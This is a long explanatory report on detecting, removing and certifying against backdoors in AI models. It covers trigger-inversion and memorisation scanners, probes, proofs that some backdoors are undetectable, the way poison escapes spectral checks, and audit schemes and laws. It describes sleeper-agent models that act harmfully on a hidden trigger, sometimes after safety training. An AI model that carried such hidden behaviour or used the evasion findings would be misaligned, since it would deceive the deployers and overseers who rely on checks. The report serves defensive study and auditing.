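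Trigger inversion also raised false alarms, because clean models can have similar weaknesses. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows in fields may rely on the grass, so adding a patch of grass to an image without a cow could make it label the image "cow". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A deployer would want to know about them too, since an attacker could exploit them, but an examiner who reported one as sabotage would be accusing an honest supplier.

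People can't always recognise a trigger from its reconstruction. In a 2024 competition, organisers planted 16 triggers in an image classifier and asked 100 people to identify each one from its reconstruction, choosing from eight options. When the reconstructions were made with a method from one of TrojAI's evaluation teams, 92% of people recognised a picture of a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

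Teams in the contests tuned their detectors to each round, and many detectors were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate or the length of training. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. An examiner who buys a scanner with an excellent score should therefore ask how closely the test models resembled the model under examination. TrojAI did not test models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and its final report describes older detection methods as computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

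### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is much harder with a language model because there is no short list of labels to try. If the attacker's response is seven tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible responses, and the examiner doesn't know the trigger for any of them.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, avoids this by searching for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model on one fixed response many times, each token of the response becomes a strong predictor of the next, even without the trigger. BAIT adds a candidate first token to the end of each of about 20 ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a backdoored model given the right first token tends to continue with the attacker's response whatever the prompt. BAIT tries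 each token in the vocabulary only as the first token, then follows the most promising continuations. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which a company selling access to a model may not provide.

Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message and samples its output under 510 settings. It then picks out pieces of text that recur, since one may contain the trigger.

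Next, the program places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects that the researchers had seen with real triggers. The model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others) largely separates the trigger from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable and differs sharply from the output without the trigger. The program ranks the candidates by a score that combines these effects. An examiner needs the model files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

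*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's detection counts. The table shows them beside BAIT's AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Scanner and type of backdoor | What the examiner needs | Detection | False alarms |
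|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, fixed response | About 20 ordinary prompts and token probabilities | AUC of 0.98 over 153 models, against an average of 0.61 for older methods | Included in the AUC |
| Microsoft, fixed response | Model files | 36 of 41 poisoned models | None among 13 clean models |
| Microsoft, insecure code | Model files | A working trigger for most of six poisoned models | Not stated separately |

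Finding 36 of 41 backdoored models without knowing what to look for is an advance on black-box testing. The false-alarm figure is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models tested. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scanner would flag about 18,600 clean models among the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues analysed on Hugging Face, and somebody would have to investigate them.

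Both scanners work best when the attacker has planted a fixed response. Varied responses, such as different security flaws in different programs, are harder to trace to a trigger, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Microsoft's scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The company tested it only on language models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

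*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor with a less definite trigger, a user who sounded obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised a distinctive string, though the paper did not fully test the scanner, which uses special markers and many sampling settings. The paper's own method ranked the related text second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. That text would have given an examiner a clue to the topic, but it would not have set off the backdoor.

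### Weak backdoors and small tests

Reese and colleagues also examined how well detection works when a backdoor succeeds less often. In one TrojAI round for language models, every planted trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and the best programs from four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. BAIT also scored 1.0 in that round, so it may have been one of the four. The evaluators then ran the four programs on 12 models whose backdoors succeeded less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

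In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The two results may differ because of the models, the detectors or the small number of models in the second test. Still, an examiner can't assume that a scanner with a perfect score will find a weaker backdoor, which may be enough for an attacker.

Some claims rest on even less evidence. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a model's answers have drifted in meaning from a normal baseline. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and calls the system production-ready, but the evaluation used only one backdoored model. It leaves tests on other models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

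### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 backdoored language models from TrojAI. They recorded the activity at the last token of each prompt as a list of numbers, **h**, and averaged it separately for prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, **d**, and the probe's score for a new prompt is

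*s* = **d** · **h**

A high score means the activity resembles that of a triggered prompt. To check that the probes weren't just recognising the end of the trigger, the researchers ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with the trigger's last word. For the best layer in each model, the AUC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal was usually strong by the fourth of 32 layers, well before the model produced its answer.

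The results depended on how the evaluators had planted the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the training examples put the attacker's response right after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. Detection rates measured on backdoors planted one way may therefore not hold for backdoors planted another way.

These probes needed examples of the trigger, which a real examiner wouldn't have. MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided this requirement in 2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally. Their model behaved normally or harmfully depending on the year mentioned in the prompt. They trained probes on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and these probes still identified triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

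But a probe scores one prompt at a time, so to find the backdoor before release, the examiner would have to give the model a prompt that sets it off. Once the model is in use, the attacker supplies that prompt, and a probe might flag it before the model acts. These probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to deciding whether to release it. The published results also come from backdoors that researchers trained in openly, and an attacker who knew about the probes might train a model to evade them.

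### Tracing how a backdoor works

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model's internal activity does. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many separate features, each active for only some inputs. An examiner might hope to find a feature that represents a hidden trigger or a harmful plan.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose backdoors switched them from English to French or German. The autoencoders' features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger had no control over the model's response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. An examiner therefore has to change a suspicious feature and observe the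 result before concluding that it causes anything.

The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. In TrojAI, sparse autoencoders had trouble isolating backdoor features without that kind of guidance. In a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the harmful action but not the situation that triggers it. They searched for internal changes that would make the model perform the action, then compared those changes with known features. This let them work out the trigger in simple test models, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

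An examiner with a short list of catastrophic actions to rule out could start this way, but a hidden loyalty might lead to many different actions. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. If this works outside the laboratory, an examiner could try each trigger the model describes to see whether it is real, though a model that describes none might still have one.

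### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners might overcome some of these difficulties, but cryptographers have proved that others will remain. This work began in 2022, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), when Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

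The 2022 results for white-box tests covered only networks with one hidden layer, and the proof applied only to examiners with limited computing power. Later work used a form of cryptographic scrambling to extend undetectable backdoors to some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

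Their own theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses *n* input values into a smaller number of values, *m*. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither greatly amplify a small change in their input nor nearly erase a large one. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

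Under these conditions, any efficient way of training such a network has a backdoored counterpart that produces almost the same distribution of finished models, including all their weights. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the two distributions is

ε ≈ √(*m*/*n*)

This distance limits every possible test, however much computing power the examiner has. If the examiner is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model, the chance of guessing correctly is at most ½ + ε/2. For a first layer that compresses 100,000 values into 1,000, ε is about 0.1, so the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time.

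The backdoor in this theorem doesn't make a chatbot follow a secret command. It lets the trainer take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical, which could help someone get past a security system, for example. The theorem measures the backdoor's strength by comparing how close a match an outsider can find with how close a match the trainer can guarantee. Again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the ratio is at least

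2^(*n*/*m*) / (β√(*nm*))

where β describes how much the later layers can stretch a change. The trainer's advantage grows exponentially with the amount of compression.

The claim that outsiders can't find such matches assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on similar problems, so there is good reason to trust the assumption, though nobody has proved it.

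Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs like these, but nobody knows where they are. Examining the weights can't settle whether a network has a backdoor, because the important difference is that the trainer of a backdoored network knows where to find such a pair.

### Poison that leaves no spectral trace

The cryptographic proofs apply only to backdoors that the trainer builds deliberately. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied poisoning with marked and mislabelled examples, an attack that doesn't need a dishonest trainer.

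Some detection methods examine how sharply a model's error curves as the input changes. A backdoor can create an unusually strong curve in the direction of the trigger, which appears as a spike in the spectrum, a list of curvature strengths in different directions. Granziol analysed this in kernel regression, a method that makes predictions from the similarity between examples and serves as a simplified model of very wide neural networks. For one common measure of similarity, the height of the spike is

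Λ = (*r*²/ℓ⁴)(Δ*f*)²

Here Δ*f* is how much the poison changes the model's output, *r* is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats examples as similar. When *r* is much smaller than ℓ, reducing *r* to a tenth cuts the spike to a hundredth but barely changes the poison's effect. The attack can therefore keep working after the spike has become too small to distinguish from the background. The proof assumes that the poisoned examples lie close together and dominate the model's response to the trigger.

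Granziol found a similar gap in deep networks that classified small photographs. As the share of poisoned images rose, the attack began to succeed before the trigger showed up in the spectrum. This doesn't rule out other tests, such as Microsoft's scanner, which uses memorised text and attention patterns. The experiments also did not cover language models.

Granziol also tested a way to weaken the poison during training by penalising the model for being too sensitive to small changes in its input. Combined with random cropping and flipping of the images, this greatly increased the amount of poison the attacker needed, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images. The theory predicts this drop, because the penalty reduces the model's ability to fit any data, clean or poisoned.

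### How far the proofs reach

The white-box theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't apply directly to today's chatbots, because developers normally train a language model's first layer instead of leaving it as a fixed table of random numbers. The attack also requires control of the training, so a stranger who posts poisoned comments couldn't carry it out. A customer who ordered a network of the vulnerable kind could probably prevent the attack by having the random first layer drawn publicly, in a way the trainer couldn't influence.

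The black-box result from 2022 is harder to dismiss because it needs only a basic assumption and doesn't depend on a special kind of network. It still requires a malicious trainer, which is unlikely when a company trains its own model, but a company that downloads one from an unknown developer has to consider the possibility.

The scanners find many backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning, and none of the proofs shows that such backdoors are undetectable. But the proofs rule out a universal detector, so no examination of a finished model could justify certifying that it has no backdoors. A certificate could reasonably state that a named scanner, with known detection and false-alarm rates on similar models, found none.

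### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer who can't rule out a backdoor could still try to remove it, most simply by training the model further on clean data. This tends to weaken broad biases and planted responses that the new examples contradict, but the largest of Hu and colleagues' agents kept its backdoor through clean post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers built backdoors into models in 2024 and found that standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. One technique, training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

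More specialised methods try to remove the backdoor by changing the model's internals. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways likely to cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the developer doesn't need to know which words trigger the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors by using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to carry the hidden behaviour, but it can also remove useful abilities.

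Defenders can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, so the undetectability proofs don't rule out removal. A sufficiently large change to the weights might destroy a backdoor that no test could find. TrojAI's later rounds tested removal, and several methods reduced attack success while keeping most of the model's accuracy. But Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be sure that nothing is left.

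A deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the treatment worked, only how it affected the model's ordinary performance. The treatment also changes the weights, so the supplier's signature and any earlier scan no longer apply.

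## Who certifies the security of AI models, and what do they check?

Auditors for the main AI certification schemes check how a company manages its AI work, or what security controls it has put around a system that uses a model. They may ask how the company looks for poisoned data, but the schemes don't require them to search the model itself, and none certifies that a model has no backdoor.

Companies sell three things as assurance. A management-system certificate covers an organisation's policies and procedures. A control assessment covers the security measures around a working system, such as a customer-service agent. A model evaluation tests one version of one model, and the evaluator might come across a backdoor but normally issues a report, not a certificate.

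### ISO/IEC 42001 and how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Accredited certification bodies audit organisations against it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

An annex to the standard lists controls. Under several of them, an organisation records where its data came from, sets requirements for its quality and documents how staff prepared it. The organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and must justify leaving any out, so the attention it gives to poisoning depends on that assessment. An auditor can confirm that the organisation has a procedure for approving datasets, and that staff followed it in a few sampled cases, without examining any dataset's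 contents.

ISO/IEC 42001 also covers much more than security, including fairness and effects on society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a certificate for the standard shows that the management system exists. A buyer who wants to know about particular security controls needs a different kind of assessment.

### HITRUST and deployed systems

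HITRUST is an American certification body that began in health care. Its AI security certification covers a deployed system and the computers and software that support it. HITRUST lists 13 threats the certification addresses, including data poisoning, model poisoning, and compromised models or datasets from other companies. It has at least 27 requirements for a system with hand-written rules and at least 41 for one built on a generative model, up to a maximum of 44.

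A company can qualify for HITRUST's certification without training a model itself. In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor sends customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o and turns the answers into reports. The vendor can seek certification because it has built the model into its own product. A job site whose staff paste applicants' résumés into a chatbot by hand can't seek certification, because the chatbot is part of someone else's system.

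Model developers can't obtain the certificate for development work alone, because HITRUST doesn't certify software that is "built but not installed". This excludes developers that only publish weights for download. A developer that also offers its model as an online service can seek a certificate for that service.

One HITRUST requirement deals directly with poisoned data. In a draft of it, HITRUST asks the company to check data for suspicious values or patterns before using it, and to remove any it finds. The check covers training data, fine-tuning data and the documents a system looks up while answering. The company may use statistics, manual inspection or automated tools.

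An outside assessor looks for a policy and a procedure, then tests samples where possible to see whether the company carried out the checks and removed the anomalies. The assessor may also review the company's own measurements of how well the process works and how it deals with problems. But the requirement sets no minimum detection rate. Suppose a supplier delivered 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 50 of them poisoned, and the company's filter flagged 30 harmless examples and none of the poisoned ones. The company could still meet the requirement if it had run the filter as planned and deleted the 30 flagged examples.

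HITRUST also requires companies to consider extra protection against poisoning, such as training methods that make a model less sensitive to altered examples. They have to repeat this evaluation at least every six months and after any security incident. The requirement covers only non-generative models, such as fraud detectors, so it doesn't apply to chatbots.

Companies that use someone else's model can also inherit the provider's results. If the provider has passed a HITRUST assessment that includes a requirement, and takes part in the inheritance programme, its customers can rely on that result instead of proving the same thing again. They can inherit four of the 44 requirements in full, including the check for poisoned data, and another 21 in part. Inheriting that check makes sense because the vendor in HITRUST's example has no access to GPT-4o's training data, but it means the assessor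 who visits the vendor may never see evidence about that data.

The certificate comes only as an addition to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. HITRUST calls it ai1 when it is added to one of the two lighter assessments, e1 and i1, and ai2 when it is added to the most thorough, r2. An ai1 certificate lasts one year and an ai2 certificate two. HITRUST reviews the outside assessor's work before issuing either, and the company can share the report with customers.

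HITRUST tells buyers in its marketing that assessment helps them confirm that a vendor can protect training data and detect tampering, which is a fair description of the controls. The same page advertises that 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments have had no breach, but this figure covers HITRUST's certifications in general and is not evidence about backdoors. HITRUST is more cautious in the specification, which states that the assessment is not exhaustive.

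### The Cloud Security Alliance and model developers

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, includes requirements written specifically for companies that train models. Version 1.1 came out in June 2026 with 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix assigns duties to different companies in the supply chain, and a separate guide describes what auditors should look for at a developer.

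The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists ten points for the auditor to verify in its entry on preventing and detecting data poisoning. The developer should validate its data sources, remove corrupted or suspicious data before training and monitor datasets for unusual patterns. It should limit who can add or change data, encrypt the data and train staff to recognise poisoning. It also needs a plan for investigating a suspected attack and repairing the damage.

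Other entries call for many of the records and access controls that protect a pipeline from tampering. Developers have to trace each data source, log every transformation and keep successive versions of their datasets. For the training pipeline as a whole, the guide tells auditors to review code in depth, examine how staff handle data, assess the training machines and interview the people who run them.

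Developers also have to hash their model checkpoints and compare the hashes at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. A yearly comparison alone could leave a swapped model in use for months. A separate control removes most of that risk by having the developer sign its models and verify the signature each time it loads one from storage.

Developers have to scan model files for malicious code and similar faults at every stage and every handover. They choose the scanner, and the auditor judges whether the choice was appropriate. In the tests by Nice described earlier, scanners gave widely different results on the same files, so two developers could both satisfy an auditor while having very different levels of protection.

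The guide's entries on adversarial attacks come closest to requiring a search for backdoors. A developer must assess the threats to each model, including opportunities for data poisoning, and run tests that simulate the most serious ones. An auditor could reasonably ask to see results from a backdoor scanner. But the entries don't name a scanner, set a detection rate or require the auditor to examine the weights, so a developer could pass with quite different tests.

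### Two levels of STAR

Companies use a programme called STAR for AI, which has a public registry, to show that they follow the matrix. At Level 1, a company answers a long questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. Nobody audits the answers, although the company can have software assess them and receive an extra badge.

Level 2 involves an independent assessment, which a company can add to an existing audit. The assessment can build on ISO/IEC 42001, the older information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, or SOC 2, a type of report in which accountants examine a service company's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* argues that older cloud-security frameworks weren't designed for risks such as model poisoning and contaminated training data, and that Level 2 addresses them.

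A listing in the registry can therefore be based on either a company's own answers or an outside assessor's findings, and a buyer has to check the level to see which. One advantage of the registry over private reports is that anyone can read a company's claims and compare them with a competitor's.

### AIUC-1 and AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also offers insurance for agents. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an overview by a consultancy that helps companies prepare for such audits, estimates that an organisation that already has good AI governance could be certified in five to ten weeks.

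Outside auditors collect evidence about a company's controls and write the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC also accredits the auditors, the first of which was the American firm Schellman. The British standards company BSI offers the same audit of operational controls, as described in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. By contrast, the organisation that writes ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't issue certificates or approve the auditors.

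Testers try to make an agent misbehave. The company AIUC gives the example of an agent that handles refunds in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The agent should be able to use only approved payment tools, within set limits. An auditor would check the settings that enforce those limits and the records of the agent's past actions. A tester would then try to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund or open restricted data.

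This kind of control could limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. If a hidden trigger made the refund agent try to send £50,000 to an attacker, a £200 limit enforced outside the model would block the payment. The limit wouldn't help if the trigger made the agent do something it was allowed to do, such as approve many small refunds for the wrong people.

CompliancePoint's list of AIUC-1's requirements doesn't mention poisoned training data or backdoors. The closest requirements are that a company check its model suppliers' data handling and security, and protect the environment where the model runs. An unofficial summary by Open Cybersecurity, however, includes data poisoning among the subjects of the quarterly tests and model integrity among the deployment checks. The two accounts may reflect different versions of AIUC-1 or different levels of detail.

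Even if the unofficial summary is right, a tester could check an agent for poisoning without searching its model for a backdoor, by putting false information into the documents or memory the agent consults and seeing whether the agent acts on it. This is a useful test of the finished agent, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model's training data.

A large number of tests can be more reassuring than it should be. ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories before certification. If an agent passed that many tests drawn at random from one kind of request, a customer could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1 in 1,900 requests of that kind. But like any black-box testing, this would provide almost no evidence about whether the agent has a secret trigger.

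### The schemes compared

The table sets out what each scheme examines. For ISO/IEC 42001, "system" means a system of management and not a piece of software.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who examines it | What it asks about poisoning | How long it lasts | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Accredited certification body | Data quality and origin; poisoning if the organisation treats it as a risk | Usually three years, with yearly audits | The certificate and its scope |
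| HITRUST ai1 or ai2 | A deployed AI system | Authorised assessor, then HITRUST | Check data for suspicious patterns and remove them | One or two years | A report, if the company shares it |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company's own account of its controls | Nobody outside, apart from an optional automated check | Questions based on the AI Controls Matrix | No outside audit to renew | Entry in a public registry |
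| STAR for AI Level 2 | Security controls around an AI service | Independent assessor | Prevention, detection and response, plus signed and hashed models | Depends on the audit it extends | Entry in a public registry |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Accredited auditor and AIUC | Nothing explicit in CompliancePoint's list | One year, with tests every three months | A report, if the company shares it |

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix places the most requirements on companies that train models. HITRUST has fewer requirements, but they are fixed and detailed, and its assessors work to them. AIUC-1 involves the most testing, almost all of it on how an agent behaves when attacked during use. A company could hold all of these certificates and still use a poisoned model, because the schemes require only reasonable precautions, not proof that they worked.

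Public evidence of adoption is mostly announcements. ThreatCluster's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches STAR for AI Level 2 Certification*, a summary on a news aggregator, names Microsoft and the customer-service company Zendesk as the first to reach Level 2, in November 2025. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice AI company with an AIUC-1 certificate. HITRUST reports that the largest cloud companies hold r2 certificates covering their AI computing services, but r2 is its general security assessment, not its AI one. These examples show that well-known companies take part, but not what share of AI suppliers do.

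### Testing one particular model

A certificate for a company or a system usually remains valid after the model in use has been replaced, since developers release new versions every few months. A model evaluation applies to only one set of weights and may not cover the company that made them or the product a customer will use.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a deployed agent is under proper control. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and sources of information, so AIUC wants a bank to reassess an agent when any of these change, or when the supplier changes the model's version, fine-tuning or safety settings.

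AIUC certifies agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is still correct. Conversely, an assessor who examines only the agent's permissions and behaviour can't establish that the model has no backdoor. A bank seriously concerned about both the agent and the model would need someone to examine the agent and someone with access to the model's weights and training records.

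Developers, specialist companies and government institutes evaluate models before release. Most of these evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find software flaws or help with dangerous chemistry, and how easily users can get around its restrictions. Evaluators could add a backdoor scan, but none of the schemes in the table requires one for certification.

### Security examination and safety audit

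People often use "AI audit" for both security examinations and general safety audits. A security examiner checks whether an unauthorised person could read, change or take control of a system, which includes checking who can edit a training dataset. A safety auditor checks whether the system or its developer could cause serious harm, including when everyone involved acts as intended. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice even if nobody has attacked it.

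According to CompliancePoint, AIUC-1 includes both security measures, such as access controls and tests with hostile inputs, and regular outside tests for harmful advice, offensive content and made-up answers. HITRUST focuses more on security and tells buyers to look elsewhere for assurance on ethics, privacy and safety.

Safety tests and security examinations can both miss a backdoor. A safety tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally, and a security examiner may find good controls around a dataset that was poisoned before it arrived. To cover this gap, someone has to treat hidden behaviour as a possible security breach and look for it in the weights.

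### European law

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning poisoning explicitly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending decisions, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the system's provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pretrained components ("model poisoning").

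Companies don't have to comply with this article yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through amendments that entered into force in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

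Technical standards will have to explain which measures count as "appropriate". *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards committee CEN, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, and its scope repeats the Act's wording on data poisoning and model poisoning. Once CEN finishes such a standard and the European Commission formally recognises it, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Until then, providers have to interpret the article for themselves.

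For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers will assess their own compliance, keep the documents for regulators and sign a declaration. Outside bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed independent approval. A European bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2028 may therefore receive a declaration covering poisoning that only the seller has signed.

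Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by testing them with adversarial inputs, and must give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The article doesn't mention backdoors or require a security certificate. A developer could do extensive adversarial testing by trying to provoke forbidden answers without ever looking for a hidden trigger.

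HITRUST says its AI assessment touches on most of the Act's security duties to some degree, and that it complements a full compliance assessment but does not replace one.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) sets out voluntary security principles for AI and lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government intended the code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications. ETSI published a technical specification later in 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, at the start of 2026.

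The code warns developers that they will probably discover poisoned web data only after training, if at all. It calls for them to document where they got public training data and how they used it, and to publish hashes of the model components they pass on to others. Like other provenance records, the documentation and hashes would help investigators trace a known backdoor to its source, but would not help them detect one.

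An organisation can follow the ETSI standard voluntarily, and a buyer can require it in a contract. Like the draft from CEN, the standard describes what companies should do, but someone else still has to decide who will check them and what evidence is enough.

### China's checks before launch

China requires a company to complete a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and the authorities review the result. The company must also register the service's algorithm with the internet regulator.

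TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that companies use for these assessments, sets numerical tests for training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. GB/T 45654, a national standard on the security of generative AI services, took over this role in November 2025, alongside another standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data.

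No Western scheme in the table sets pass marks like these, but the marks measure illegal and politically or socially harmful content, not poisoning. Such content is fairly common on the web and easy to recognise, while backdoor poison can be extremely rare. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 155 million, the number in the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Even if a reviewer found one, the dataset could still pass, because the rules allow up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

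This kind of sample would work much better on a small fine-tuning dataset. If 50 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly contain some of them, though the reviewers might not recognise them.

### American buyers, states and the White House

American law goes further on AI bought for defence than on commercial models. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to incorporate it into its procurement rules. The framework should address supply-chain risks including data poisoning and tampering by adversaries.

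The section points to CMMC, the department's existing certification programme for contractors, as something to build on. CMMC checks whether a company protects sensitive government information on its computers, which is mainly a matter of confidentiality. To protect integrity as well, the department would have to add requirements on the origin of data, changes to weights and tests of the finished model.

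Two California bills from 2025 addressed the organisations and people who certify or audit AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in personal injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditor misconduct. Both bills were about AI audits in general. A register would make it easier to check who an auditor is, but a registered auditor could still lack the skills or access to look for a backdoor.

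The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An audit of internal controls is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to an examination of a model's weights, so on its own it would give customers little information about backdoors. The companies could go further by giving the auditors access to weights and training records and publishing which tests the auditors ran.

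## How far can a deployer rely on a certificate?

A deployer can rely on a good certificate to show only that a named examiner ran certain tests on one exact model and found none of the faults those tests can detect. No examination can rule out every backdoor. The main schemes don't yet certify a model's weights even in this limited way, so most of the evidence on how far to rely on certificates comes from other AI audits and from older kinds of security certification.

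### What a certificate should contain

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI companies and lists what an audit report should cover. Auditors would describe the risks they examined, anything they left out and why, how they reached their conclusions, and how confident they are in them. They would also state the conditions their conclusions depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings.

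A certificate about backdoors needs more detail. The table gives possible entries for an invented model.

| Entry | Example | Use to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | A hash of every weight file and settings file | Checking that its own copy is the one the examiner tested |
| Threats considered | Malicious code in the files and backdoors with a fixed response, but not hidden loyalties | Knowing what nobody looked for |
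| Examiner's access | Full weights for six weeks and a list of datasets, but not the data | Judging what the examiner could have missed |
| Tests and error rates | A named scanner that found 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones in earlier trials | Deciding how much a clean result is worth |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after the tests | Knowing when to ask for a new examination |
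| Grounds for withdrawal | A newer scanner finds a backdoor, or the developer's records prove false | Knowing what would make the certificate invalid |

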